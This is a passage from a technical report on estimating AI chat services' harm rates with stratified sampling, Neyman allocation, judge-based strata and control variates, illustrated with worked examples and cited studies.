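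In the version of the chat service where 1% of prompts fail 10% of the time, knowing exactly which prompts these are would remove 9.9% of the variance. 100,000 labels would then give the same precision as 111,000 labels without that knowledge. Halving the standard error requires removing 75% of the variance, which is possible only if some prompts fail at least 75% of the time. An evaluator can exceed this limit by sampling risky strata at a higher rate than their share of traffic, or by using a judge that also reads the response.

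Finding q directly would mean finding the worst prompt, but the share of variance that inputs explain is easy to measure. The evaluator takes the harmful responses from a plain random sample and generates one new response to each of the prompts behind them. Let r be the fraction of new responses that are also harmful. Prompts enter this group with probability proportional to H(x), so r estimates E[H²]/μ, and

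Var(H)/Var(h) = (r − μ)/(1 − μ)

For rare failures this is almost equal to r. If 30 of 100 prompts fail again, the inputs explain about 30% of the variance. The test needs 100 labels beyond the original sample, and its standard error is at most 5 percentage points. The failures must come from a random sample, because failures that testers searched for may repeat at a very different rate.

### Jumps

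If a system always gives the same response to the same input, a 0/1 harm function equals 1 inside some failure region and 0 outside it. A low-degree polynomial cannot follow the jump at the boundary, so fitting a polynomial in each cell gains little. Stratification alone still helps, because most small cells lie entirely inside or outside the region.

He and Owen (2014), in *Extensible grids*, calculated how much stratification helps when the boundary has a finite area A. In the simplest version of the argument, the evaluator cuts the cube into n equal cells with sides of length n^(−1/d) and draws one random point in each.

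1. A cell adds to the variance only if the boundary passes through it, since the score is constant in every other cell.
2. Each boundary cell lies within one cell diagonal, √d · n^(−1/d), of the boundary. All the points this close to the boundary form a layer with a volume of about 2A√d · n^(−1/d).
3. Each cell has volume 1/n, so the layer has room for at most about 2A√d · n^(1−1/d) cells.
4. A 0/1 score has a variance of at most 1/4, and each cell has a weight of 1/n in the estimate. The variance of the estimate is therefore at most about

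(1/n²) · (1/4) · 2A√d · n^(1−1/d) = ½A√d · n^(−1−1/d)

The standard error is the square root of this variance, so it is of order n^(−1/2−1/(2d)). He and Owen obtain n^(−1/2−1/d) for a function with bounded slope and no jumps, so the jump halves the improvement over the exponent −1/2.

They proved both rates for strata that do not have to be cubes. They make the strata by cutting a space-filling curve, a line that winds through the whole cube, into n equal pieces. This gives the same rates as a grid but works for any n, not only n = m^d.

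For example, suppose inputs have two coordinates between 0 and 1, and the system fails whenever they add up to less than 1. If we divide the inputs into a grid of 10 by 10 cells and evaluate one input from each, the failure boundary runs diagonally through ten cells and splits each in half. The variance of the estimate is 10 · (1/4)/100² = 0.00025, so the standard error is 0.016. Plain sampling with the same 100 evaluations has a standard error of 0.050, which is about three times as large. With 10,000 evaluations, the standard error of plain sampling is ten times that of stratified sampling.

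In higher dimensions, the boundary passes through a much larger share of the cells. The table shows how many times smaller the error becomes with a million evaluations, again ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | Smooth function, s = 2 | 0/1 function with a finite boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 32 |
| 10 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 1.15 |
| 768 | 1.04 | 1.01 |

If only a few coordinates determine the boundary, the evaluator should stratify on those alone. For example, a simulator might have 50 settings, but if the car brakes too late only when the rain is heavy and its speed is above a certain threshold, the failure region depends on just two of them.

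Randomness in the outputs can smooth out jumps in the harm function, because the harm function is an average over those outputs. Hoyt and Owen show that averaging a function over one of its variables can turn a jump into a smooth slope. In one of their examples, this keeps the mean dimension bounded where it would otherwise grow like √d, although in another it makes the mean dimension somewhat larger. A chatbot close to the edge of refusing may fail 20% of the time on one prompt and 30% on a slightly different one, instead of switching from never to always. This makes the harm function smoother but the evaluator's scores noisier.

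All of this assumes that failures form regions larger than the cells. Suppose instead that they are scattered so evenly that every cell contains the same share p of failing inputs. The variance inside each cell is then p(1 − p), and the variance of the stratified estimate is

(1/n²) · n · p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)/n

This equals the variance of plain sampling. In the version of the chat service where 0.1% of prompts always fail, the inputs explain all of the variance. But if those prompts are spread evenly among harmless ones, grouping similar prompts into strata will remove none of it.

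The evaluator can test proposed strata in almost the same way as before. For each harmful response in a plain random sample, the evaluator draws another prompt at random from the same stratum and labels the response to it. If a fraction r of these new responses are harmful, proportional sampling removes a share (r − μ)/(1 − μ) of the variance. Suppose harm recurs in 60 of 100 cases when the evaluator repeats the same prompt, but in only 5 of 100 when the evaluator draws another prompt from the same stratum. The prompts then explain about 60% of the variance, but these strata explain only about 5%. Finer or better-chosen strata might explain more.

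### Discrete inputs

Text is discrete, so the condition that a harm function have s derivatives has no meaning until the evaluator represents text as numbers. An embedding does this, usually placing texts with similar meanings close together. It gives a distance between prompts, but does not guarantee that a system behaves similarly on nearby prompts.

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) measured how much small changes in wording affect whether a model refuses a prompt. They collected about 10,000 harmless prompts that resemble risky ones, in groups of close paraphrases, and ran each model at temperature 0 so that wording rather than chance would explain most differences. Two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused 4.7% of the prompts. They compared each refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the same model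 had accepted. By their measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals were seriously inconsistent with these neighbours, but only 0.4% of Qwen's were.

Local behaviour can therefore differ greatly even when the average is the same. However, the measure scores how differently a model processes the two prompts, based on word representations and predicted probabilities, so the score cannot be converted into a gain from stratification. The paraphrases also needed a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with the original, so some may have changed its meaning.

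*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 families of easy questions. Each family contains four versions of a question, which differ in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of single tries correctly. When models had to answer all four versions correctly on four tries each, the average fell to 85.8%.

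This drop combines the randomness of repeated tries with the differences between versions. If wrong answers were spread at random, 16 tries at 97% accuracy would all succeed only 61% of the time. Even the lowest of the five scores, 80.5%, is well above that, so the wrong answers cluster in certain families. This clustering helps stratification because related questions share a failure rate to some extent. However, the questions are puzzles, not harmful requests, and Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

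Other studies find less sensitivity to wording. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks and attributed much of the reported sensitivity to rigid scoring, which marks a correct answer wrong if it uses an unexpected phrase. When language-model judges scored the answers instead, the results varied much less across 12 prompt templates. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers asked four models whether to deal first with a living subject or an object, then reworded 262 of the questions and found no statistically reliable change in the models' average behaviour. But an unchanged average is weak evidence of smoothness, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

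A model's output can depend more on its instruction than on its input. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested small language models as content moderators that decide whether to flag a text. Rewording the instruction reduced Llama 3.1 8B's false-alarm rate on one benchmark from 97% to 49%, and swapping the letters that stood for the two answers reduced it to 33%. For Qwen2.5 7B, the same rewording raised the rate only from 21% to 24%. A developer normally uses the same instruction for all inputs, so an evaluator can learn little from these results about neighbouring prompts. But they are a good reason to keep a judge's instruction the same throughout an evaluation.

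A variant of the repeat test can show whether a particular system's harm function meets the conditions, which none of these studies can do. For each failing prompt in a random sample, the evaluator finds a nearby prompt in the logs by embedding distance and labels a response to it. If these neighbours fail almost as often as the original prompts do on a second try, the harm function changes little over that distance. If they fail no more often than an average prompt, the distance is useless for forming strata. Neighbours from the logs are better for this test than artificial paraphrases, which may be closer together than any two prompts in the sample.

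Failures can also follow a pattern unrelated to distance. Kim and colleagues took templates of school mathematics problems, filled in each one with about 100,000 combinations of names and numbers, and recorded which of the resulting problems three small models got wrong. In one template, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, involved the fraction 2/7. In another, 81% of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite involved an area of 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong. In a third, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B involved one cup of water, which the model needlessly converted into 16 teaspoons.

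Such a function is not smooth in any useful sense, because problems with the fraction 2/7 fail while problems with nearby fractions rarely do. A stratum containing every problem with 2/7 would still capture most of the failures. Strata only need to separate inputs with different failure rates, which doesn't require a measure of distance between inputs.

The concentration was much weaker in some other cases. Kim and colleagues measured how unevenly the failures were spread across each parameter's values, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the most uneven parameter scored 0.98 in one template but only 0.21 in another, where the model failed more often. They counted a failure only when a majority vote over many responses was wrong or tied. Voting filters out one-off errors, and the failures became more concentrated as the number of votes increased. Users of a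 chat service usually see a single response, so the failures they see would be less concentrated.

When harmful responses are rare, stratifying with proportional sampling reduces the variance only slightly, even if a small group of prompts produces most of them. Suppose that 5% of the chat service's prompts account for 82% of its harmful responses. The rate of harmful responses is 1.64% in this group and 0.02% elsewhere. Separating the two groups removes only 1.2% of the variance, because most of the remaining variance comes from not knowing which risky prompts will produce harmful responses. To benefit from the concentration, the evaluator has to sample the risky group more heavily than its 5% share, as Kim and colleagues' estimator does.

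### Unbounded severity

A severity scale without an upper limit can make the variance infinite. The standard error of plain sampling then no longer exists, and control variates may not improve the rate at which the error shrinks. Blanchet and colleagues found the exact point at which this happens for averages of f^q, a power of some function f. Their theorem covers functions whose derivatives up to order s have a finite average p-th power, where p is greater than 2 and also greater than q. Control variates do not improve the convergence rate if

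s < d(2q − p)/(2pq)

Below this threshold, f can have spikes so high that f^q has infinite variance. For example, if harm grows with the square of some underlying error, so that q = 2, and p = 3, the threshold is d/12. In 24 dimensions, f would then need more than two derivatives for a control variate to improve the rate.

For the plain average of f, q equals 1 and the threshold is negative, so the theorem's conditions rule out the problem. Heavy tails affect a plain average when p is less than 2. Kunsch's *Linear Monte Carlo quadrature with optimal confidence intervals* covers this case. For functions with too few derivatives to guarantee continuity, the error of SCV shrinks like n^(−(1 + s/d − 1/p)). With p = 1, s = 1 and d = 10, this is n^(−0.1), so reducing the error tenfold takes ten billion times as many evaluations.

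Plain sampling converges slowly when the harm scores have infinite variance. Suppose that the least severe harm scores 1, and that the probability of a score above t is t^(−1.5). The average score is 3, but the variance is infinite. With n labels, the typical error shrinks like n^(−1/3), so each extra decimal digit of accuracy takes a thousand times as many labels, instead of the hundred times needed when the variance is finite. If the exponent were −1, the expected harm would be infinite too.

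Below their threshold, Blanchet and colleagues recommend replacing every score above some limit M with M. This makes the variance finite but biases the estimate downwards. They increase M with the sample size to keep the bias and the standard error in balance. In the example, the limit is about 464 for 10,000 labels. The cap lowers the average by about 0.09, and the standard error is also about 0.09. When the largest harms matter most, an evaluator should be reluctant to cap them, and should at least report how many scores reached the limit.

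None of this applies to 0/1 scores, or any other severity scale with a fixed maximum, because their variance is always finite. It is the severity of what Blanchet and colleagues call "rare and extreme events" that can make the variance infinite. Plain sampling of bounded scores converges at its usual rate, however rare the failures are.

For an open-ended scale, the evaluator can square every score and divide the largest square by the sum of all the squares. If the variance is finite, this ratio tends towards zero as the sample grows. A ratio that stays large as labels accumulate is a sign that the reported standard error is unreliable. A small ratio is less informative, because the sample may not contain the worst harms. If a harm with a score of 100 occurs once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it.

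## Dividing inputs into strata and allocating the sample

Stratified sampling requires only groups with different failure rates and known shares of traffic, so it works even when the harm function is not smooth. The gain depends on how the evaluator forms the groups and how many labels each group gets.

### The estimate and its variance

Suppose the evaluator divides traffic into K strata. Stratum k makes up a share Wₖ of traffic, and its harm scores have mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. The evaluator labels nₖ randomly chosen responses from each stratum, averages their scores to get h̄ₖ, and weights the averages by traffic share:

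μ̂ = Σ Wₖ h̄ₖ

This estimate is unbiased if the evaluator fixes the numbers nₖ in advance and every stratum gets at least one label. Each average has variance σₖ²/nₖ, so

Var(μ̂) = Σ Wₖ² σₖ² / nₖ

Proportional allocation gives each stratum its traffic share of the n labels, nₖ = nWₖ. The variance becomes

(1/n) Σ Wₖ σₖ²

The variance of plain sampling is that of proportional allocation plus (1/n) Σ Wₖ(μₖ − μ)², which comes from differences between the strata's averages. Proportional allocation is therefore never worse than plain sampling, apart from rounding, as Carpentier and Munos (2012) point out in *Adaptive Stratified Sampling for Monte-Carlo integration of Differentiable functions*.

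Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, minimises the variance for a given number of labels. Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, derive it one label at a time. Adding a label to stratum k lowers the variance by

Wₖ² σₖ² / (nₖ(nₖ + 1))

The best place for the next label is wherever this reduction is largest. If the evaluator keeps following this rule, the reductions become nearly equal across strata, which happens when nₖ is proportional to Wₖσₖ:

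nₖ = n · Wₖσₖ / Σ Wⱼσⱼ

Substituting this into the variance formula gives

(1/n) (Σ Wₖ σₖ)²

When failures are scored 0 or 1 and are rare, σₖ is close to the square root of the stratum's failure rate. A stratum with 100 times the failure rate of another should therefore get ten times as many labels per unit of traffic. If labels cost more in some strata, the evaluator divides each Wₖσₖ by the square root of the cost per label in that stratum.

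### The judge's flag as a stratum

In the chat service, the judge flags 1.09% of responses, and 8.3% of those are harmful. Of the other 98.91%, 0.010% are harmful. The standard deviations are 0.275 for flagged responses and 0.010 for unflagged ones.

With proportional allocation, Σ Wₖσₖ² is 0.000926, compared with 0.000999 for plain sampling, so the variance falls by only 7%. Neyman allocation gives the flagged stratum 0.0030/0.0129, or 23%, of the labels, because Wₖσₖ is 0.0030 for that stratum and 0.0099 for the unflagged one. The squared sum, (Σ Wₖσₖ)², is 0.000168, about one sixth of the variance of plain sampling.

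| Share of labels on flagged responses | Variance compared with plain sampling | Labels for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1% (proportional) | 0.93 | 92,600 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 20,000 |
| 23% (Neyman) | 0.17 | 16,800 |
| 50% (equal) | 0.22 | 21,600 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 99,900 |

Allocating anywhere from 10% to 50% of the labels to flagged responses cuts the variance at least 4.6-fold, so the evaluator doesn't need the exact optimum. But the whole gain disappears if 90% of the labels go to them.

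Finding enough flagged responses also costs money. Neyman allocation calls for about 3,900 of them, and the judge has to read about 356,000 responses to find that many. At 1 cent per call this adds about $3,600 to a labelling bill of $33,500. Plain sampling would cost $200,000. (These figures assume that the responses are already in the logs. Generating new ones would add another $3,600.)

Most of the remaining error comes from harmful responses that the judge misses. The evaluator can expect to find about 320 harmful responses in the flagged sample but only one or two in the unflagged sample, and the unflagged stratum contributes 77% of the variance. Using a judge that catches 99% of harmful responses instead of 90% would raise the gain from six-fold to 25-fold, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it only to about eight-fold. For this purpose, a developer should generally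 tune the judge to miss less harm, even if it flags more harmless responses.

The judge's errors do not bias the estimate, because the harm scores come from human labels. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) likewise notes that using an inaccurate or unfair classifier to sort online comments into strata makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it. The judge's flag can also serve as a control variate.

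### Ways to form strata

Strata based on topic or use case are easy to explain, and the evaluator can form them before generating any responses. But topics rarely separate harmful responses from harmless ones well. If medical questions make up 10% of the chat service's traffic and fail at a rate of 0.4%, six times the rate elsewhere, Neyman allocation reduces the variance by only 13%, and proportional allocation by 0.1%.

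Stratifying by topic reduces the variance of an estimate much more when most of the variance in scores lies between topics. Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, measured how relevant Pinterest's search results were to users' queries. They formed strata by combining a query's subject, such as beauty or art, with its popularity, and used optimal allocation. With 2,000 queries, the standard deviation they report fell by about 48%, from 0.184 to 0.096. The smallest change that an experiment could reliably detect fell from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less, partly because a language model fine-tuned on human ratings let Pinterest label larger samples. Relevance scores differ widely between queries, but most harm scores are zero on every topic, so a safety evaluator should not expect a similar gain from topics alone.

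Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, used capability areas as strata for testing 304 language models on a bank of 207,843 Chinese questions. For each model, they sampled 5% of the questions in each stratum to estimate the variance, then allocated the remaining budget by Neyman's formula with the cost adjustment. This cut the cost of evaluation by 70%, from $69,000 to $20,700. For a subset of 50 models, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.96 with the ranking from the full question bank.

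The saving is relative to asking every question, so it does not show that Neyman allocation beats plain random sampling. If 30% of the cost covered 30% of the questions, each model answered about 62,000. A plain random sample of that size would estimate a 60% score with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points, which is probably precise enough to rank most models correctly.

**Embedding clusters and predicted failure.** An evaluator can group inputs by the similarity of their embeddings or by a model's estimate of how likely the system is to fail on each one. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on image classification. It estimated the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using ten strata for each dataset. Strata based on CLIP's own confidence generally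 worked better than clusters of its image embeddings, and confidence scores from a larger, more accurate version of CLIP worked better still.

Fogliato and colleagues give a theoretical reason for this result. They prove that if the predicted chance of success is correct for every input, the best strata for proportional allocation depend only on that prediction. For example, if the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on each of two images, putting them in separate strata does not make the estimate more precise, even if they look quite different.

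The gain varied widely between datasets. Stratified sampling reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 (small images of animals and vehicles) and about five on photographs of cars. It saved no labels on frames from a simulated maze, where CLIP's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

Gains on language models have been smaller. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, asked a smaller model each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. They used the same answers to approximate Neyman allocation, so they needed no pilot labels. On a set of academic questions, proportional allocation reduced the mean squared error by 9% compared with plain sampling, and their method reduced it by 16%. Neyman allocation with the true standard deviations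 reduced it by 17%, so better strata would help more than better allocation. Across four benchmarks, the method reduced the number of labels needed by 15% to 28%.

**Judge score.** A judge that reads the response can separate harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. In *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling*, Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues estimated how much language models disagreed, on average, with human raters about the relevance of documents to search queries. They used the models' own judgments as strata, sampled proportionally, and added human labels until the 95% confidence interval was narrow enough to estimate the average disagreement to within 0.05.

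With one stratum per rating, they needed between 22% and 76% fewer human labels than with plain sampling, depending on the model and the document collection. In the best case, where they also split the strata by the probability the model gave to its rating, the number of labels fell from 824 to 115. The rating predicted mistakes better than any other single feature they tried, including the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model gives its own output a lower probability.

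Stratification can also increase the number of labels needed. When Merlo and colleagues estimated Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, using two strata raised the number of labels for one model from 1,298 to 3,025. They attribute this to very unequal strata, since more than 85% of the documents had the same rating and their formula for κ requires many labels from every stratum. A harm rate is a simple average, so unequal strata are not a problem in themselves.

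Many judges give a score instead of a yes-or-no flag, so the evaluator must choose where to divide the strata. Park, Byon and colleagues derive the condition for the best boundaries under Neyman allocation in *Strata Design for Variance Reduction in Stochastic Simulation*. For 0/1 scores, the odds of failure at the boundary should equal the geometric mean of the odds in the two strata on either side (the square root of their product). In the chat service, the odds of harm are 0.090 for flagged responses and 0.00010 for unflagged ones, so the boundary should be near √(0.090 × 0.00010) = 0.003. The evaluator should therefore flag any response with more than about a 0.3% chance of being harmful, which is a much lower threshold than one for blocking responses. Moving the boundary changes the rates on both sides, so the evaluator has to repeat the calculation until the boundary stops changing.

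Another option is to drop the strata and use a form of importance sampling in which each response's sampling probability rises with its risk score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) takes this approach.

### When a pilot finds no harm

Neyman allocation needs the standard deviation within each stratum, which the evaluator doesn't know. The evaluator can label a small pilot sample in each stratum, estimate the standard deviations and put the estimates into the formula, but the resulting allocation can be very poor when failures are rare.

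Suppose the evaluator of the chat service can collect 16,750 labels and starts by labeling 1,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged responses. The unflagged sample contains 0.5 harmful responses on average and has a 60% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation of the unflagged stratum is zero, and the formula allocates all the remaining 10,750 labels to flagged responses.

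The estimate is then about 0.090% instead of the true 0.100%, because it leaves out all the harm that the judge misses. The calculated error comes from the flagged stratum alone, so the evaluator would typically report a 95% interval from 0.085% to 0.095%, which excludes the true rate. A larger budget would narrow this interval without correcting the estimate, because every extra label would go to the flagged stratum.

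If the pilot finds harm, the evaluator keeps sampling the unflagged stratum, and further labels correct an estimate that was too high. If the pilot finds no harm, the evaluator stops sampling that stratum, so the estimate stays too low. Over many repetitions, the average estimate is therefore about 4% below the true rate. The evaluator can remove this bias by using the pilot only to set the allocation and basing the estimate on new labels from every stratum, but then the pilot's 6,000 labels don't contribute to the estimate.

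Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, studied a similar problem in experiments that compare a treatment group with a control group, where the pilot stays small while the main experiment grows without limit. Neyman allocation did worse than equal groups when the two groups had similar variances, or when rare, extreme outcomes produced much of the variance. Unflagged responses are an extreme case of the second condition because about 1 in 10,000 produces all the variance in that stratum. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) also studies two-group experiments and concludes that the loss "comes from trusting a small estimate", not from a large variance in the population.

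Morikawa and colleagues compared allocation methods in simulations with five strata, whose error rates ranged from 2% to 35%. Neyman allocation based on a small pilot had a mean squared error 3.8 to 38 times that of an oracle allocation, which used the true standard deviations. Equal allocation had a mean squared error at most 1.5 times that of the oracle.

The same pattern appeared in a text classifier's mistakes on real online comments, grouped into five strata by the classifier's confidence. The pilot-based method had 1.3 times the oracle's error with 100 labels and almost 16 times the oracle's error with 2,000. The ratio grew because the oracle kept improving while the pilot-based method gave some strata too few labels.

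Overconfident predictions can cause the same failure without a pilot. When Fogliato and colleagues estimated the standard deviations from CLIP's confidence scores, Neyman allocation was sometimes worse than plain sampling. On one dataset, it gave too few labels to images that CLIP was nearly certain about, although CLIP's accuracy on them varied considerably. Calibrating the confidence scores against labelled data prevented these losses when the scores came from the larger model. They recommend proportional allocation by default, and Neyman allocation only with well-calibrated predictions. Proportional allocation is safe, but in the chat service it would give up almost all of the gain.

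### Keeping every stratum sampled

The simplest remedy is to set a minimum number of labels for each stratum. For example, the evaluator can allocate half of the labels by traffic share and the other half by the estimated Neyman formula. The variance is then at most twice that of proportional allocation, however inaccurate the estimated standard deviations are. If the pilot finds no harm in the chat service's unflagged responses, this rule still gives them about 49% of the labels and cuts the variance 4.6-fold.

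Minimum samples also help ensure that small groups important for fairness or safety get enough labels. Morikawa and colleagues warn that minimising the error of a single average may leave few labels for such groups. They recommend minimum quotas and separate, pre-specified measures for them.

A second remedy is to smooth the variance estimates by adding one imaginary harmful and one imaginary harmless response to each pilot sample before calculating the failure rate. After 5,000 harmless responses, the estimated rate is 1/5,002, or 0.02%, instead of zero. Neyman's formula then gives 18% of the labels to flagged responses, and the variance falls 5.8-fold, almost as much as with the true standard deviations.

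The right amount of smoothing depends on the failure rate. Liu and colleagues add 0.75 to every estimated standard deviation, which worked well on exam questions that models often get wrong. In the chat service, this constant would be 75 times the true standard deviation of the unflagged stratum, so flagged responses would get only 1.5% of the labels and the variance would fall by a factor of 1.4.

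*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) describes a more cautious approach from 1975 that uses the pilot only to choose between proportional and estimated Neyman allocation.

The third remedy is to update the allocation as labels arrive. Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, analyse an algorithm called MC-UCB. It starts with two labels in each stratum, then repeatedly adds a label to the stratum with the highest value of

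(Wₖ/nₖ) · (σ̂ₖ + A/√nₖ)

Here σ̂ₖ is the current estimate of the standard deviation, and A/√nₖ is an allowance for the error in that estimate. A stratum with no observed harm still has this allowance, so the algorithm samples it again. Carpentier and Munos prove that the variance exceeds that of the ideal Neyman allocation by at most order K^(1/3) · n^(−4/3), ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the variance is of order 1/n, the extra variance from not knowing the standard deviations becomes negligible in comparison as n grows. No method can improve on this rate for strata of equal size.

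The constant A is large in theory, so the allowance may be much larger than the standard deviation of rare failures. If the allowance dominates, the number of labels in each stratum becomes roughly proportional to Wₖ^(2/3). In the chat service, flagged responses would then get 4.7% of the labels. MC-UCB would therefore be inefficient at first, but it would still cut the variance 3.4-fold.

TS-Neyman, the method of Morikawa and colleagues, randomises the variance estimates instead of raising them. At each step, it draws a plausible variance for each stratum from a probability distribution that narrows as labels accumulate. It then adds a label to the stratum where the drawn variances predict the largest reduction in error. On the comment data, its mean squared error was within 8% of the oracle's at every budget. With 2,000 labels, it allocated 695 to the least-confident stratum, while the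 oracle allocated 703 and a method that used the latest variance estimates unchanged allocated 1,506.

Both adaptive methods choose one label at a time, but human reviewers usually work in batches. Morikawa and colleagues list batches and delayed results among the conditions that could disrupt the early allocation. The lowest error rate in any stratum they tested was about 2%, roughly 200 times the rate among the unflagged responses. For very rare harm, fixed minimum samples and smoothing are easier to plan and check.

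### Wrong stratum weights

Wrong stratum weights bias the estimate, and labeling more responses doesn't remove the bias. Suppose the judge flagged 1.5% of responses last month, and the evaluator uses that figure as the flagged stratum's weight this month, when the correct share is 1.09%. The estimate then averages 0.134%, which is 34% too high.

Even up-to-date weights have random error if they are estimated from a sample. Estimating the flagged share from 10,000 judged responses adds an error of about 8.6% to the estimated harm rate. Finding enough flagged responses takes 356,000 judge calls anyway, and using all of them to estimate the share reduces the added error to 1.4%.

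The weights must also describe the population being measured. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021) estimated how many comments on Reddit were political, using ten strata based on a classifier's score. It used separate weights and separate labelled samples for political and non-political forums. Changing only the weights would have biased the estimates if comments with the same score were more often political in one type of forum than in the other. For the same reason, an evaluator who wants a harm rate for each country should check whether flagged responses are equally likely to be harmful in every country.

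### Too many strata

If the evaluator knew the true standard deviations, finer strata would never increase the variance under Neyman allocation. In practice, more strata mean fewer labels in each, which makes the estimated standard deviations less reliable. Liu and colleagues had the lowest average error with five strata, which reduced the mean squared error by 16% compared with plain sampling. Two strata reduced it by 12% and eight by 14%. In one of Merlo and colleagues' tests, going from five strata to seven raised the number of labels needed from 818 to 879, even though they used proportional sampling.

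Carpentier and Munos calculated that the best number of strata for a budget of n labels is of order n^(d/(d+3)) when the strata are based on d coordinates and the harm function is continuous with bounded slope. With a single coordinate, such as a judge's score, this is n^(1/4), which suggests about ten strata for 10,000 labels if the unknown constant factor is close to 1. In a test on the price of a financial option, the error first fell and then rose as they added strata, and the best number was higher for 2,000 samples than for 200.

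Rare failures are a reason to use fewer strata than this. Splitting the unflagged responses into ten equal groups would leave each with about 1,300 of the 12,900 labels in the Neyman allocation. Even if harm were equally common in all ten, each group's labels would have an 88% chance of including no harmful responses. The evaluator could not tell from these labels which groups needed more labels, so the split would help only if the judge's scores already showed where the missed harm was likely to be.

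## Choosing a control variate and correcting for its errors

Neyman allocation uses the judge's flag before labelling to decide which responses reviewers should read, while a control variate uses it afterwards to correct the average of the labels. A control variate needs only a plain random sample of labels.

### The estimator and its best coefficient

Suppose the evaluator has n responses with both a label h and a judge score g, and N other responses with only a judge score. Both sets are random samples of the same traffic. Write h̄ for the average label, ḡ for the judge's average score on the labelled responses and Ḡ for its average score on the unlabelled ones. The estimate is

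μ̂ = h̄ + β(Ḡ − ḡ)

The coefficient β sets the strength of the correction, and β = 0 gives plain sampling. The two sets are independent, so their variances add. With σ² for the variance of the labels,

Var(μ̂) = (1/n)[σ² − 2β·Cov(h, g) + β²·Var(g)] + (1/N)·β²·Var(g)

The covariance Cov(h, g) is positive when the judge tends to give higher scores to more harmful responses. The variance is a quadratic in β, and setting its derivative to zero gives the best coefficient:

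β* = N/(n + N) · Cov(h, g)/Var(g)

Substituting β* back into the variance gives

Var(μ̂) = (σ²/n)(1 − ρ²·N/(n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between judge score and label. If N is much larger than n, the control variate removes a share ρ² of the variance, so halving the number of labels takes a correlation of about 0.71. If N equals n, even a perfect judge removes only half the variance.

For example, suppose 10% of the responses to a set of provocative prompts are harmful, and the judge again flags 90% of harmful responses and 1% of harmless ones. Then ρ² is 0.80. With 1,000 labelled and 9,000 unlabelled responses, the best coefficient is 0.81. If 11.2% of the labelled responses are harmful, and the judge flags 11.0% of the labelled responses and 9.9% of the unlabelled ones, the corrected estimate is 11.2% + 0.81 · (9.9% − 11.0%) = 10.3%. The correction reduces the standard error from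 0.95 to 0.50 percentage points, which would otherwise take about 3,600 labels.

### Why a biased judge does not bias the estimate

Ḡ and ḡ have the same expected value, so for any fixed β the correction is zero on average. If a judge scores every response 0.2 too high, both averages rise by 0.2 and the estimate stays the same. But errors that vary from one response to the next make the estimate less precise, because they move ḡ for reasons unrelated to harm.

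With β = 1, the estimate is the judge's average score plus its average error on the labelled responses. This is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to get valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the predictor. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best β from the data. Mani, Xu and colleagues point out in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that survey statisticians already knew PPI as the difference estimator and PPI++ as the generalized regression estimator. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix use the survey version to correct ChatGPT's scores of documents with a subset that people have scored.

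Using β = 1 can give a much higher variance than ignoring the judge. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance in terms of the judge's error rates. When N is large, the variance is (d − b²)/n, where d is the share of responses on which the judge and the label disagree and b is the judge's bias. In the chat service, where 0.1% of responses are harmful, d is 1.009% and b is 0.989 percentage points. The variance is therefore 0.00999/n, ten times that of plain sampling. The best β in this case is 0.083.

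An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can instead subtract the false-alarm rate (1%) from the flag rate and divide by the difference between the detection rate (90%) and the false-alarm rate. For the chat service this gives (1.089% − 1%)/(90% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But an evaluator who believes the false-alarm rate is 0.9% gets 0.21%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into a maximum-likelihood estimate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that, with 0/1 scores, no unbiased estimator using the same labels and judge scores can have a lower variance than PPI with the best β. A method that models the error rates can therefore do better only by accepting some bias or by using outside information about the judge.

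### The base-rate effect

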